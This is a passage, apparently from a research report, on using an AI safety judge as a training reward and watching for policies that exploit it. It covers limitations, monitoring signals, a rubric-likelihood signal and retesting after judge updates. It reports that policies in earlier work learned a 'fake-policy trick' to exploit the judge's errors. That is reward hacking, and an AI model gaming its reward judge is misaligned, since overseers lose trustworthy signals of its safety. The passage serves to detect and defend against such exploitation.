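The policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each main setting had two runs. Nearly all the evidence about probability rewards comes from one judge. The researchers set only the threshold rule in advance and derived the criteria for passing the other stages from their results. Nobody has yet tested whether a bad judge would fail those criteria in a new study.

The short training may matter most. The Jev runs stopped at 300 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores jumped, apparently because they had learned the fake-policy trick. Passed harm fell over the 300 steps, which is encouraging but is little evidence of what a policy might learn in a longer run.

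### What to watch during training

The reward is a poor warning sign because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. A developer can instead regularly score a sample of responses with at least two reference judges, preferably ones with different weaknesses. The gate-pass rate, the passed-harm rate, and refusals on harmless prompts are all worth recording. People should also label some of the responses that every judge passed.

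Testing only the final model is risky. In one Llama run with the probability reward, HarmBench attack success was 3.3% at step 100, 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. In a run that used only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, attack success was 73% at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no reference judge. At intervals, the policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares how likely the policy is to write the same text with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the criteria. In all four main runs, the signal closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Nobody has tested it on harmful outputs, where a policy might learn the rules and still find ways to exploit the judge's errors.

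### What to repeat when the judge changes

Jev changed from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0 during the study. Running all 4,324 offline responses through the new version cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, and neither had any confident false alarms. The old threshold still met the accuracy rule with the new version.

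The first two rows of the table give the study's advice for an update or a replacement. The last two rows follow from the results with yes/no rewards and from Lyu and colleagues' work on exposure.

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New version of the same judge | Offline tests, the threshold check, and the measurements in any run that trains with the new version |
| Different judge | All four stages |
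| Same judge, different form of reward | The measurements during training |
| Different starting policy | An estimate of how often it writes the responses the judge misses, then the measurements during training |

A threshold that still works should stay the same. Reapplying the rule to version 1.14.0 would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two responses in the set of 100, and Jev would have passed more responses without a second check.
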